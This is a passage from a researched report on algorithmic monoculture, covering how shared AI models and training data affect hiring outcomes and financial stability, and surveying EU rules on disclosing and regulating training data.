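The losses in their worked examples are small. With two firms and three candidates, sharing an algorithm lowered the total quality of hires by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, average quality fell from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms, when firms choose their own sources of advice, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what it would be under the best possible combination of sources. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Raghavan's co-author Jon Kleinberg.)

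To see why, take each person hired under the best combination. Sometimes another firm has already hired that person, so their value is not lost. Otherwise, the person is still available, and the firm could have done at least as well, on average, by switching to the source it uses in the best combination. Since it chose not to switch, it must already be doing at least that well. One of these two cases must account for at least half the value.

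The proof assumes that a ranking is more likely than not to put the better of any two candidates first. A ranking that systematically underrates some group breaks this assumption, and if the bias is severe enough, there is no limit to the loss. Flawed training data can cause this bias, so the guarantee may fail in the cases where diversifying the data would matter most.

### How applicants can gain from a shared system

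In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) studied a larger market in which applicants also choose between firms. Each applicant has a true value, which firms can only estimate. The firms either share one estimate of each applicant or make their own independent estimates. Each firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimate is above its cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that exactly fills the jobs.

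The same number of people get jobs whether firms share one estimate of each applicant or make separate estimates. When firms share an estimate, anyone who clears the bar at one firm clears it at all of them and can take their first choice. When firms make separate estimates, an applicant has several chances to impress one of them, which pushes up the bar, and people more often have to settle for a firm they like less. Applicants are therefore better off on average with the shared estimate, in the sense that those who are hired get jobs they like more.

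Strong applicants may still prefer separate estimates. Suppose ten firms judge one such applicant separately, and each is 30% likely to make an offer. The applicant has a 97% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.7¹⁰), but only a 30% chance of one from their favourite firm. With a shared estimate and a lower hiring threshold, they might have an 80% chance of an offer from every firm, including their favourite, and a 20% chance of no offers. Applicants with savings might be more willing to take that risk than those with rent due.

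Firms do better with separate estimates. As the number of firms grows, almost everyone they hire is among the best applicants, because at least one firm will probably recognise a strong applicant even if each firm's estimate is noisy. This holds only if very large errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that if large errors are common enough, separate estimates eventually do no better than hiring at random.

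Separate estimates also reward people who apply to many places. Peng and Garg note that students who sent 15 or more college applications through a common American system were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. With a shared estimate, extra applications don't affect whether someone is accepted. But Peng and Garg did not model bias, so their results do not show that applicants would gain from a shared system that underrates some of them.

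### Twenty firms with different language models

Kim and colleagues used résumé ratings from 20 language models to simulate how correlated errors could affect job applicants. In each simulated market, all the firms advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

If 20 firms each rejected 75% of applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants would have got none. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would have caused, but left far more than independent decisions would. Limiting the firms to models from one company, or to each company's latest model, increased exclusion only slightly.

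Firms are right to agree on some rejections. If 15% of applicants were clearly unsuited to the job, good recruiters would all reject them, even if they judged everyone else independently. That would account for most of the 20% who got no interview. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable for this reason, but the simulation does not show how much of it was acceptable. Perfect judges would all interview the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75%, so a low rate of exclusion does not always mean good decisions.

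Kim and colleagues then gave each firm a single job to fill, so the number of people hired no longer depended on the models. As Peng and Garg's theory predicts, applicants who got jobs liked their jobs best when all the firms used the same model. Applying to more firms also helped less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one. When firms chose at random, they were seven times as likely.

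For employers, however, the greater accuracy of the latest models was worth more than the extra variety of randomly chosen ones. Judged by the researchers' own ratings of the applicants, firms hired best when they used the latest models, even though these agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did.

### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies real decisions, using records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

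To build a model for a client, pymetrics had at least 50 of the client's current employees play the games. It then trained the model to distinguish their results from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics did not recommend those who scored below 0.5, which happened in about 42% of applications. The researchers count this as a rejection because employers received an average of 2,404 applications per position and were unlikely to look at those that pymetrics had not recommended.

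The researchers grouped people by how many positions they had applied to and counted those whom pymetrics recommended for none. They compared this count with the number expected if each position had rejected applicants independently at its usual rate. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, about 3% would have got none.

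Rejection from every position was more common than expected, regardless of how many applications people made. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all of them, but that is only about 20 people. The evidence is stronger for people who made fewer applications, since 368,192 applied to two positions and 101,518 to three.

Part of the excess may come from real differences between applicants. Someone who would be bad at four similar jobs should be rejected from all four, and the researchers had no independent measure of how well anyone would have done. They point to an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, rejection from every position was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. However, Kline and colleagues designed the applications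 to be about equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree on. We would expect less agreement in that experiment even if real employers often reject the same weak applicants.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 applicants with usable results, so no one was rejected by every model. But people do not apply for every job, so the researchers simulated applications to the kinds of position each person might plausibly choose. In these simulations, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

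### Racial gaps that an average can hide

American regulators use a rule of thumb to spot possible discrimination in hiring. An employer may face an investigation if it selects people from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, and the gap is statistically significant.

Across all positions combined, pymetrics passed this test, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants and 5.3% failed for Asian applicants. These positions were popular, receiving 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended both groups for these positions as often as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants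 would have succeeded.

The gaps appeared even though the games did not ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. Most applicants did not report their race, so the true number of affected applications could be higher. However, the study did not compare these gaps with those at employers that used a variety of vendors. It therefore shows that a shared vendor can spread unequal treatment across many employers, but not that using different vendors would reduce it.

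Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test for discrimination position by position, instead of merging a vendor's results from many employers. They also want government agencies to track people whom many employers reject, for example by obtaining vendors' records, and to monitor how widely employers share hiring algorithms. Finally, they ask legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. They fear that, without such a requirement, their critical findings could discourage other companies from sharing data.

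### Shared data or a shared vendor?

The study cannot separate the effect of shared training data from that of a shared vendor. The models were trained on different employees as examples of success, but their examples of other people came from the same database. They also used the same methods and mostly the same games.

The models also shared applicants' own data, because each applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days and other employers' models reused them. If someone played badly because they were ill, every model would receive the same misleading results, even if each had been trained on separate data. Letting people play again would fix this, but diversifying the training data would not.

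Pymetrics could test these explanations by retraining its models with a separate set of comparison players for each employer. If far fewer people were then rejected by every employer they applied to, the shared database would be part of the cause. Pymetrics could also ask some applicants to replay the games for each application. If that reduced these rejections more, employers would gain more from fresh assessments than from different training data.

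### The case that monoculture is less harmful than it looks

Hedden and Raghavan examine the objections to algorithmic monoculture, mostly in hiring, and conclude that critics have exaggerated these objections. Besides their argument about the fixed number of jobs, they reject the idea that a shared ranking turns one rejection into many. If a firm hires its first choice, the runner-up moves to the top of the same list at the next firm. Separate rankings can also shut out a good candidate. If two firms each have one job and a different favourite, a candidate whom both rank second gets neither job.

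Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, argues that what matters is whether a human ever considers an application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is usually of little value to someone who does not get the job, though they accept that it can provide practice and encouragement. Their reply seems right for a single vacancy, but less so for someone who never gets an interview anywhere. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment itself makes future interviews less likely.

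A shared algorithm might also keep the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan find this implausible because any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. The pymetrics models, however, scored people for up to 330 days on stored game results, which a new qualification would not have changed. Many months of rejection can do lasting harm even if the ranking eventually changes.

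Another objection is that a shared system gives people too little control over their prospects, or is too tempting to game. A trick that fools one algorithm is more useful if every employer uses that algorithm. But with separate algorithms, an applicant can still learn to fool the one used by a chosen employer. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that these effects count both for and against a shared system. For instance, the opportunity to try again elsewhere is valuable, but it most helps people with the resources to make many applications.

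Separate hiring algorithms can together find good candidates that one algorithm would miss, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. One proposal for avoiding this loss of information is to combine the separate algorithms into an ensemble that all employers share. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of many independent estimates hired slightly better people than firms that each used their own estimate. Both did better than firms that shared a single ordinary estimate.

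This is a good argument for pooling information, but it does not make diverse data unnecessary. An ensemble can correct an error only if some of its members do not make it, so somebody still has to build models that differ. Competing employers would also have to pay for these models and agree to share them, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical. On the other hand, they point out that real algorithms and recruiters make correlated mistakes, so separate systems would bring smaller gains than they would if their errors were independent.

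The objection they find perhaps most compelling is that a shared system may stop learning about people it has underrated. Suppose employers try a few graduates of an excellent new training course, who happen to do badly, and then stop hiring from it. If there is a 20% chance of such an unlucky start, employers who pool their experience will wrongly abandon the course 20% of the time. Three groups of employers who learn separately will all abandon it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Otherwise, any groups that abandoned the course may eventually notice the success of those that kept hiring from it.

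Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this result for choices that do not use up the options, such as which product to recommend. In hiring, firms that cannot get their first choice have to try someone else, so some exploration happens anyway. In their hiring simulations, separate systems still learned more than an ordinary shared one, but a shared ensemble that started with all the same information chose better people than either.

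### Adding randomness instead of new data

An employer that cannot obtain different data could make some of its decisions by lottery. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), by Jain, Creel and Wilson, proposes lotteries in which people with stronger claims have better odds. One reason is that early luck can affect later chances. If many people have similar claims to a first job, those who get it will have stronger claims to the next one, and the others may fall further behind each time.

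Lotteries do not always reduce exclusion. Two firms that each interview a different half of the applicants leave nobody out, but if each picked half at random, a quarter of applicants would get no interview. Jain, Creel and Wilson find that lotteries help if exclusion is already common enough or there are enough decision-makers.

Adding a lottery differs from using new data. In a hypothetical market, five firms share a ranking of 100 applicants and each interviews the top 25. The ranking wrongly puts eight strong applicants below that line. Each firm could instead interview the top 20 and choose five others by its own lottery. Or one firm could switch to a model trained on different data, which replaces six of its 25 choices with six of the eight overlooked applicants.

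| | Applicants with no interview | Overlooked strong applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| All five firms use the shared ranking | 75 | 0 |
| Each firm fills five places by lottery | about 58 | about 2 |
| One firm uses a model trained on different data | 69 | 6 |

The lottery gives many more people an interview, but with the new data, three times as many deserving people get one. Randomness makes decisions less alike but adds no information about who is good. Giving people with higher scores better odds would not help the eight either, because the scores come from the flawed ranking.

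However, the new data helps only if it fills the right gap. If it has the same gap as the old data, the firm that switches will find none of the eight, while the lottery will still find about two. A lottery also costs little, can start immediately, and doesn't require anyone to know what the data lacks.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) offers some evidence on which kinds of variety help. It compared models of similar accuracy and counted the qualified people whom every model rejected. In one test, 32% of people were qualified but there were places for only 25%, so even a perfect model would have rejected 22% of the qualified people.

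| How the models differed | Qualified people rejected by every model |
|---|---|
| Different facts about each person | 10% |
| Different random samples of the training data | 16% |
| Small random changes to the model's parameters | 27% |
| Different order of the training data | 29% |

Models that used different facts about people left out far fewer qualified people than models that differed only by chance. Models trained on resampled data fell in between. This suggests that retraining a model with a little extra randomness is a poor substitute for new information. The comparison did not test lotteries, which an employer can make as random as it likes.

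Fairness is also disputed. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that when some candidates are better than others, fairness may require hiring the best. That is a good reason not to use a lottery when candidates differ greatly in ability, but a weaker one when their scores differ by less than the model's usual error.

Lotteries can eventually improve the data too. An employer that hires only people its model recommends never finds out how the others would have performed. If it hires a few of those others at random and records how they perform, it can train its next model on evidence that its old records could not contain.

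## Shared models and data in finance

Correlated mistakes can grow in financial markets in a way that they do not in medicine or hiring. When an investment fund sells shares, it lowers the price that every other fund sees, and some of those funds may then sell too. A hospital's software that misreads an X-ray does not change the X-rays at other hospitals.

The fear is that firms whose models learn from similar data will get similar signals. If those signals turn bad, the firms would sell at the same time, and the falling prices would lead them to sell even more. Diversifying the data can interrupt this sequence only near its start, where similar data leads to similar signals.

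### The early warnings

Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey gave an early warning about shared data in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020). Gensler was then a professor at MIT and later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to MIT Sloan, they warned that models built on the same datasets were likely to make "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep", leading investors to crowd into the same trades. They concluded that deep learning would probably increase systemic risk, according to Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023).

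The Financial Stability Board (FSB) had already warned in 2017 that large banks might become more vulnerable to shocks if they increasingly depended on "similar algorithms or data streams", according to Valley News.

In *Good AI, bad for banks?*, Kerbl compared reports by five institutions, including the International Monetary Fund, the FSB and the European Central Bank (ECB), and found that all five treated herding as a core risk. Writing for the ECB, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned in *The rise of artificial intelligence* that widespread use of AI could make markets more correlated.

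Kerbl doubts that AI will make herding much worse. Firms have used trading algorithms and common data sources for decades, and investors with different holdings may act differently on the same advice. Each trade also moves the price, which makes the next identical trade less attractive.

When others sell a share, its price falls, so investors who trade on what they think it is worth have less reason to sell. But some firms have rules that require them to sell when the price falls, so each sale by someone else adds to the pressure on them to sell.

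### Selling on a signal and selling on a price

Suppose five funds hold the same shares, and each fund that sells lowers the price by 2% of its starting level. Each fund must sell once the price has fallen by a set percentage, called its risk limit. In the first case, every fund has a limit of 5%. In the second, the five limits are 5%, 8%, 11%, 14% and 17%.

The table shows how far the price falls after two kinds of shock. In one, an error in a single dataset makes every model trained on it recommend selling. In the other, bad news from outside lowers the price by 5%.

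| | Error in one dataset | Bad news from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, same risk limit | 10% | 15% |
| Different data, same risk limit | 2% | 15% |
| Same data, different risk limits | 10% | 7% |
| Different data, different risk limits | 2% | 7% |

Using different training data stops the error from spreading, because one fund's sale is too small to reach any other fund's limit. It doesn't help with the bad news, since all the funds see the same price. Different limits do help in that case, because the first fund's sale takes the fall to 7%, which is not enough to make the second fund sell.

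Different data protects the market only if few of the datasets contain the error. For example, five funds might each have to sell if the price falls by 5%. If three of them have the error in their datasets and their sales lower the price by 6%, the other two must also sell, although there was nothing wrong with their data.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, expresses the feedback in a formula. Suppose each fall of 1% leads to sales that lower the price by another κ%. An initial fall of 1% then grows to

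1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ) per cent,

provided κ is below 1. If κ is 0.5, the fall doubles, and if κ is 0.8, it becomes five times as large. Similar views make the first wave of selling larger, while automatic selling rules raise κ.

### An outage is a different problem

Firms that share an AI provider can also lose its service at the same time. In June 2026, a provider suspended two advanced models because of a US export-control order, and European users abruptly lost access, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Access to one of the models returned weeks later.

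The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) treats provider outages separately from correlated trading. The distinction is useful because an outage stops firms from acting, while correlated models make them act in the same way. A backup model from another provider can replace one that is offline, but it may recommend the same bad trade if both models learned from the same data.

### A simulated market of AI advisers

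Kohli built a simulated market to find out what makes AI-managed investments dangerous. Its clients invest through AI advisers that run on a few foundation models. On each simulated day:

1. Each adviser forms a view of 20 stocks. Part of the view is common to all the foundation models, part is specific to the adviser's own model, and part is specific to the client. Recent returns also influence it.
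2. If the client talks to the adviser that day, the adviser updates its target portfolio. Such conversations are more likely after a large market move.
3. An automatic check looks at the client's risk. Half of the advisers cut their holdings when prices become too volatile, and 30% halve them when the client's portfolio has lost more than 15% from its peak.
4. The advisers trade immediately, and their combined trades move prices.

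The stocks' underlying returns come from real records of large American companies from 1990 to 2022. One foundation model serves 80.5% of clients, the leading chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026. Kohli assumes, based on earlier research, that the models share about half of the variation in their views.

The formula for the effective number of models then implies that the advisers' views are equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Dividing the clients evenly among very many providers would raise this number only to about 3.5, because the providers' views would still overlap.

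Kohli mainly measures how far the advisers themselves push down the whole market in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This loss is at least 1.4% if they manage 5% of the market and at least 2.2% if they manage 15%. The table shows how various changes affected the loss at the 5% share.

| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | none measurable |
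| Much more personal advice | +6% |
| A large amount of random noise in each adviser's view | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A limit on AI advisers' trading on days when it is unusually heavy | −35% |
| Different settings for the automatic risk checks | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% |

Changing the automatic trading worked, but making the advisers' views more varied did not. The three changes combined had no measurable cost to clients. The random noise made advisers trade far more and cost clients about 2.3% a year.

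The worst losses did not fall even when different providers had fully independent views, which is the closest the simulation comes to training every model on entirely different data. When advisers acted more strongly on their views, the loss was higher with independent views (2.05%) than with a single provider (1.44%).

The main reason is that an adviser with a favourable view of one company buys its shares and sells others, which mostly moves money between stocks and has little effect on the market as a whole. The automatic checks, by contrast, make many advisers reduce their holdings of all their stocks at the same time.

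The higher losses with independent views also depend on the assumption that prices move with the square root of the imbalance between buying and selling. One unit of selling lowers the price of a balanced stock by one point, but by only about a quarter of a point if the stock already has four units of unabsorbed buying or selling. Advisers with a shared view create many such imbalances, which happen to soften a later general sell-off. When Kohli made price moves proportional to the imbalance instead, neither a single provider nor independent views had a clear advantage.

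### Crowding and false information

Similar views can still distort the prices of individual stocks. When Kohli made advisers act more strongly on their views, the largest single-stock moves relative to the market grew from 3.3% to 4.5%, while market-wide losses hardly changed. Kohli attributes this crowding to model concentration.

But using ten equal providers reduced the crowding by only 1%, or 5% when advisers acted strongly on their views. The simulation is therefore better evidence that strong, shared views cause crowding than that adding providers prevents it. This comparison kept the overlap between providers' views fixed. Training models on more varied data might reduce that overlap, and so might reduce crowding more than adding providers does.

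Concentration matters much more if one provider goes wrong. Kohli made some models too pessimistic for five days, as false news or tampered data might. The table shows the largest market fall this caused.

| Models affected | Largest fall |
|---|---|
| One provider serving 80% of clients | 1.05% |
| One provider serving 40% of clients | 0.67% |
| One provider serving 10% of clients | 0.19% |
| All providers, with one dominant | 1.22% |
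| All providers, with ten equal | 1.28% |

Having many providers limits the damage only if the false information does not reach them all. Training them on different data could help keep some unaffected, but several datasets can contain the same planted text. The three changes to automatic trading reduced the fall from 1.22% to 0.64% even when every provider was affected.

### From the simulation to real crashes

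Kohli also replayed real market falls with AI advisers managing 10% of the market, and found that the danger was greatest in fast crashes. In the crash of 2020, when the stocks fell 39.7% from their peak, the advisers deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. With the three changes to automatic trading, they deepened it by about 2.5 points, although this estimate is very uncertain. In the slower crisis of 2008, they made the fall slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought again before the bottom.

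The most effective change depended on the selling rule. When every adviser sold in response to volatility, varying the settings cut the worst losses by 65%, and spreading trades over five days cut them by 19%. When every adviser sold after a large loss, spreading trades cut the worst losses by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect.

The exact percentages are not very reliable because the simulation is simplified. The simulated advisers follow simple rules instead of running on real language models, the market contains only 20 large American stocks, and no traders try to profit from the advisers' predictable sales. Such traders could soften a crash or make it worse.

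Training firms' models on different data cannot stop the firms from selling together if they share a risk limit or all react to the same falling price, but it can make it less likely that they all start selling because of the same mistake.

### A run on a simulated fund

A different experiment compared two kinds of AI investor in a game that resembles a bank run. Kartik Anand and three other economists describe it in the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which presents their views, not the bank's. Several investors each own shares in a fund and must decide whether to withdraw their money. If too many withdraw, the fund can fail even when the economy is sound enough for it to survive otherwise.

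Some of the investors were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from their payoffs. The others were language models, which read a description of the situation and reasoned about what to do.

The Q-learning investors all withdrew their money, even when the economy was strong enough for the fund to survive if everyone left. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Leaving the fund brings a small but certain return, while staying brings nothing if the fund defaults. After each default, the algorithm lowers its estimate of the value of staying.

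For example, suppose that leaving pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, or 1.8 on average. An algorithm that gives half its weight to the latest result will lower its estimate for staying from 1.8 to 0.9 after one default. It will then choose to leave, and if it never tries staying again, it won't get the results that would correct its estimate. Employers who abandon a good training course after a few unlucky hires make the same mistake.

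The language models never left when the economy was strong. In middling conditions, where it makes sense to do whatever the others do, their choices were hard to predict. Identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so shared training data does not always lead to the same decision.

Different inputs do not always lead to different decisions. When the researchers gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the models' beliefs became more alike and they took the same action, because the information gave them a reason to prefer one belief to another. The private information made no difference to the Q-learning investors.

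The experiment did not vary the models' training data, and the models read the private information just before deciding. But it shows that how a model makes decisions can matter a great deal. A regulator who required investors to use different datasets could still face a run if all their models learned from losses in the same way.

### What financial authorities propose

The main financial authorities mostly propose to watch the risks more closely, strengthen firms and markets against shocks, and oversee important providers. None appears to make more varied training data a central part of its response.

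| Body | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board | Monitoring AI use; sound practices for firms that adopt it |
| Bank of England | Monitoring, scenario analysis and simulations; oversight of critical providers; possibly new limits on trading in a crisis |
| Scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board | Changes to capital and liquidity rules; better circuit breakers; labels showing where AI is used; stronger supervision |
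| European Central Bank paper, November 2026 | Better data on AI use; oversight of critical providers; changes to market safeguards |

The FSB's 2024 report named correlated markets as a risk and recommended monitoring, stronger regulation and good governance, according to Altiorem's *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. In June 2026 the FSB began consulting on sound practices for firms to adopt AI responsibly, as Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, noted in a speech that month.

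*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) was written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system. Among the features of AI that can worsen systemic risk, it ranks the difficulty of monitoring AI first, dependence on a few providers second, and the widespread use of similar models third. It also supports competition policy, which might bring in more providers, but more providers would not necessarily mean more varied data.

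*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) appeared in the ECB's twice-yearly review of financial risks. Its recommendations, as listed by EconoTimes, concern data on the use of AI rather than the data that models learn from. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) presents reliance on a few providers as an operational risk, more like an outage than correlated trading.

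### Would these measures prevent simultaneous selling?

Kohli simulated 240 economies and tried to predict their worst market-wide losses from earlier data. A measure based on the AI advisers' combined trades, price volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in those losses in economies held back for testing, while the concentration of providers explained none of it. If real markets behave similarly, a regulator would learn little about the risk of a crash from counting how many firms use each model, though the count would show how many firms one faulty model could affect.

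The Bank of England is also trying to find out when AI traders would herd. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for stress tests specific to AI, and Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told the committee that the Bank was developing simulations with partners abroad.

Oversight of providers mainly helps with outages. The British government can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten financial stability, but it had designated none by December 2025. Such rules may do little about a model that runs without interruption but gives many firms the same bad advice.

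Circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large fall, work whether the selling began with shared data, shared rules or real bad news. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) lists among possible safeguards a "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash. But such measures act late. In Kohli's simulation, a limit that applied to AI trading before a crash worked better if firms also varied their risk settings and spread out their trades. A strict limit on its own interrupted trading on more than half of all days, while a looser limit combined with those two measures did so on 0.7% of days.

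Higher capital requirements can reduce forced selling. Suppose a firm holds $100 million of assets, funded by $5 million of its own capital and $95 million of borrowing, and its assets may not exceed 20 times its capital. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the firm has $99 million of assets and $4 million of capital. It may now hold only $80 million of assets, so it must sell $19 million. With $10 million of capital and a limit of ten times, the same loss would force it to sell only $9 million. If it could temporarily use some of its capital without breaking the limit, it might not need to sell at all. Axios suggested that higher capital requirements might be the simplest and most effective response to AI's risks.

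More varied training data may do more to improve lending decisions than to prevent a sudden crash. The Bank of England warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. Such a mistake can build up over years without falling prices pushing firms to act together. A lender whose model was trained on different records might notice that certain loans are riskier than its rivals think, and make fewer of them.

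Diversifying training data also has a limit. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that AI learns from the past and struggles with unprecedented events. Ten banks could train on ten separate sets of mortgage records, but if all the records come from years when house prices rose, none will cover a fall in prices. Older records or records from other countries might help.

### What real markets show so far

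No one seems to have traced a market crash to AI models that shared training data. The best-documented cases involve shared rules or positions. Before the crash of October 1987, institutions managed $60–90 billion of shares under a strategy called portfolio insurance, which involved selling as prices fell. In August 2007, funds that used quantitative models and held similar investments sold them at the same time. These cases show that simultaneous selling is dangerous, but not that different training data would have prevented it.

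Algorithms that use machine learning already account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, according to the ECB study of AI investors. That figure covers many kinds of algorithm, so it does not show how similar their decisions are. Kohli cites research that found a correlation of 0.78 between two leading language models' assessments of financial sentiment, but similar assessments need not lead to similar trades.

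Firms still give the newer kinds of AI little freedom to trade. The Brussels Times reports that Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, cited a 2026 survey in a speech, saying that 5% of asset managers in it let AI make investment recommendations or trades autonomously or semi-autonomously. In April 2026, Breeden wrote that British financial firms had not adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would create systemic risk, but that the risks could grow quickly. In June she said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

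Ordinary investors may be adopting AI faster. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. But people who ask a chatbot about a stock may not follow its advice, and the survey cannot show whether they made the same trades at the same time.

The suspension of the two models in June 2026 could provide a better test. Researchers could compare European firms that had used the models with similar firms that had not. If the affected firms' trades became less alike during the suspension, that would be evidence that a shared model had been coordinating them. To separate the effect of training data, researchers would also need to compare firms that switched to a model trained on much the same data with firms that switched to one trained on different data. All of this would depend on regulators obtaining records of which firms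 used which models, because today's trading records do not show which model, if any, was used for each trade.

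## Policies to reduce dependence on a few datasets and models

The EU requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, which may help buyers notice when two models share sources. But no major AI law seems to require institutions to use models trained on different data. Most policies aimed directly at correlated failure are still proposals, and there is little evidence on whether they would reduce it.

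| Policy | What it would change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public summaries of training data | What outsiders know about the data | EU law, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Data-quality rules for high-risk systems | Each system's own data | EU law, delayed until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Tests of whether models fail together | What outsiders know about the errors | One-off studies; regular monitoring is a proposal |
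| Public money for unusual data and models | The data and models on offer | Proposal; some specialised models already exist |
| Buying a second, different system | The models an agency uses | Proposal |
| Limits on concentration | Providers' market shares | Proposal |
| Insurance terms | What companies pay for shared risks | Insurers are starting to adapt |

### What developers must disclose

The duty to publish a summary comes from Article 53 of the EU AI Act. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. Developers that do not comply risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to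 Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI).

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers fill in. They must name:

- every large public dataset they used, meaning one that supplies more than 3% of their public data of that type, such as text or images;
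- the top 10% of the websites they crawled, ranked by how much content each supplied (smaller companies can list fewer);
- any model on the market whose output they used as synthetic training data;
- the original model, if theirs is a modified version of one already on the market.

This should reveal some hidden connections. For example, if three developers trained their models on the output of the same teacher model, each would have to name it. Developers also can't avoid listing a large dataset by splitting it into small pieces.

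However, the form does not cover how much of the data came from each source. Two developers who list the same four public datasets could therefore have summaries that look the same even if their mixes are very different. If both take 88% of their public text from the first dataset and 4% from each of the others, their mixes are identical. If one of them instead takes 88% from the second dataset and 4% from each of the others, the mixes have only 16% in common.

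The Commission left out the exact mix to protect trade secrets. For the same reason, a developer that licenses data has to disclose only that it does so and the type of data, such as text or images. It has to name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known. Small public datasets can also go unnamed, though they may matter most for rare cases. If two models learned about a rare tumour from the same small, badly labelled collection, their summaries might not show it.

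The Commission wants the summaries to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data is, so that they can prevent discrimination and respect different languages and cultures. This concerns diversity within one model's data, and the Commission does not list comparing different models' data as a purpose of the summaries.

Developers were slow to comply. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only four summaries by January 2026, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Enforcement began after that, giving these companies more reason to publish.

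Blankvoort and colleagues scored each document for transparency and usefulness. The summary for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while the Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. But a buyer may learn little about overlap even from a high-scoring summary. Bria 3.2's summary scored 95% for usefulness, although the model used only licensed data, about which the form requires very little information.

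Another of the four summaries was for Bielik, a Polish model fine-tuned from one of Mistral's. A developer that modifies a model only has to describe the data it added, and Mistral had published no summary. A buyer could therefore learn that Bielik depended on a Mistral model, but not what data that model was trained on.

The AI Office could collect each developer's full data mix in confidence and publish only how much training data each pair of models shares. Buyers could then avoid pairs that share the most. This would leave out most narrow products, such as a skin-lesion classifier trained from scratch, because Article 53 covers only general-purpose models.

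### Rules on the quality of data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets standards for the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU delayed them by sixteen months (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*). For AI in certain regulated products, they will apply from August 2028.

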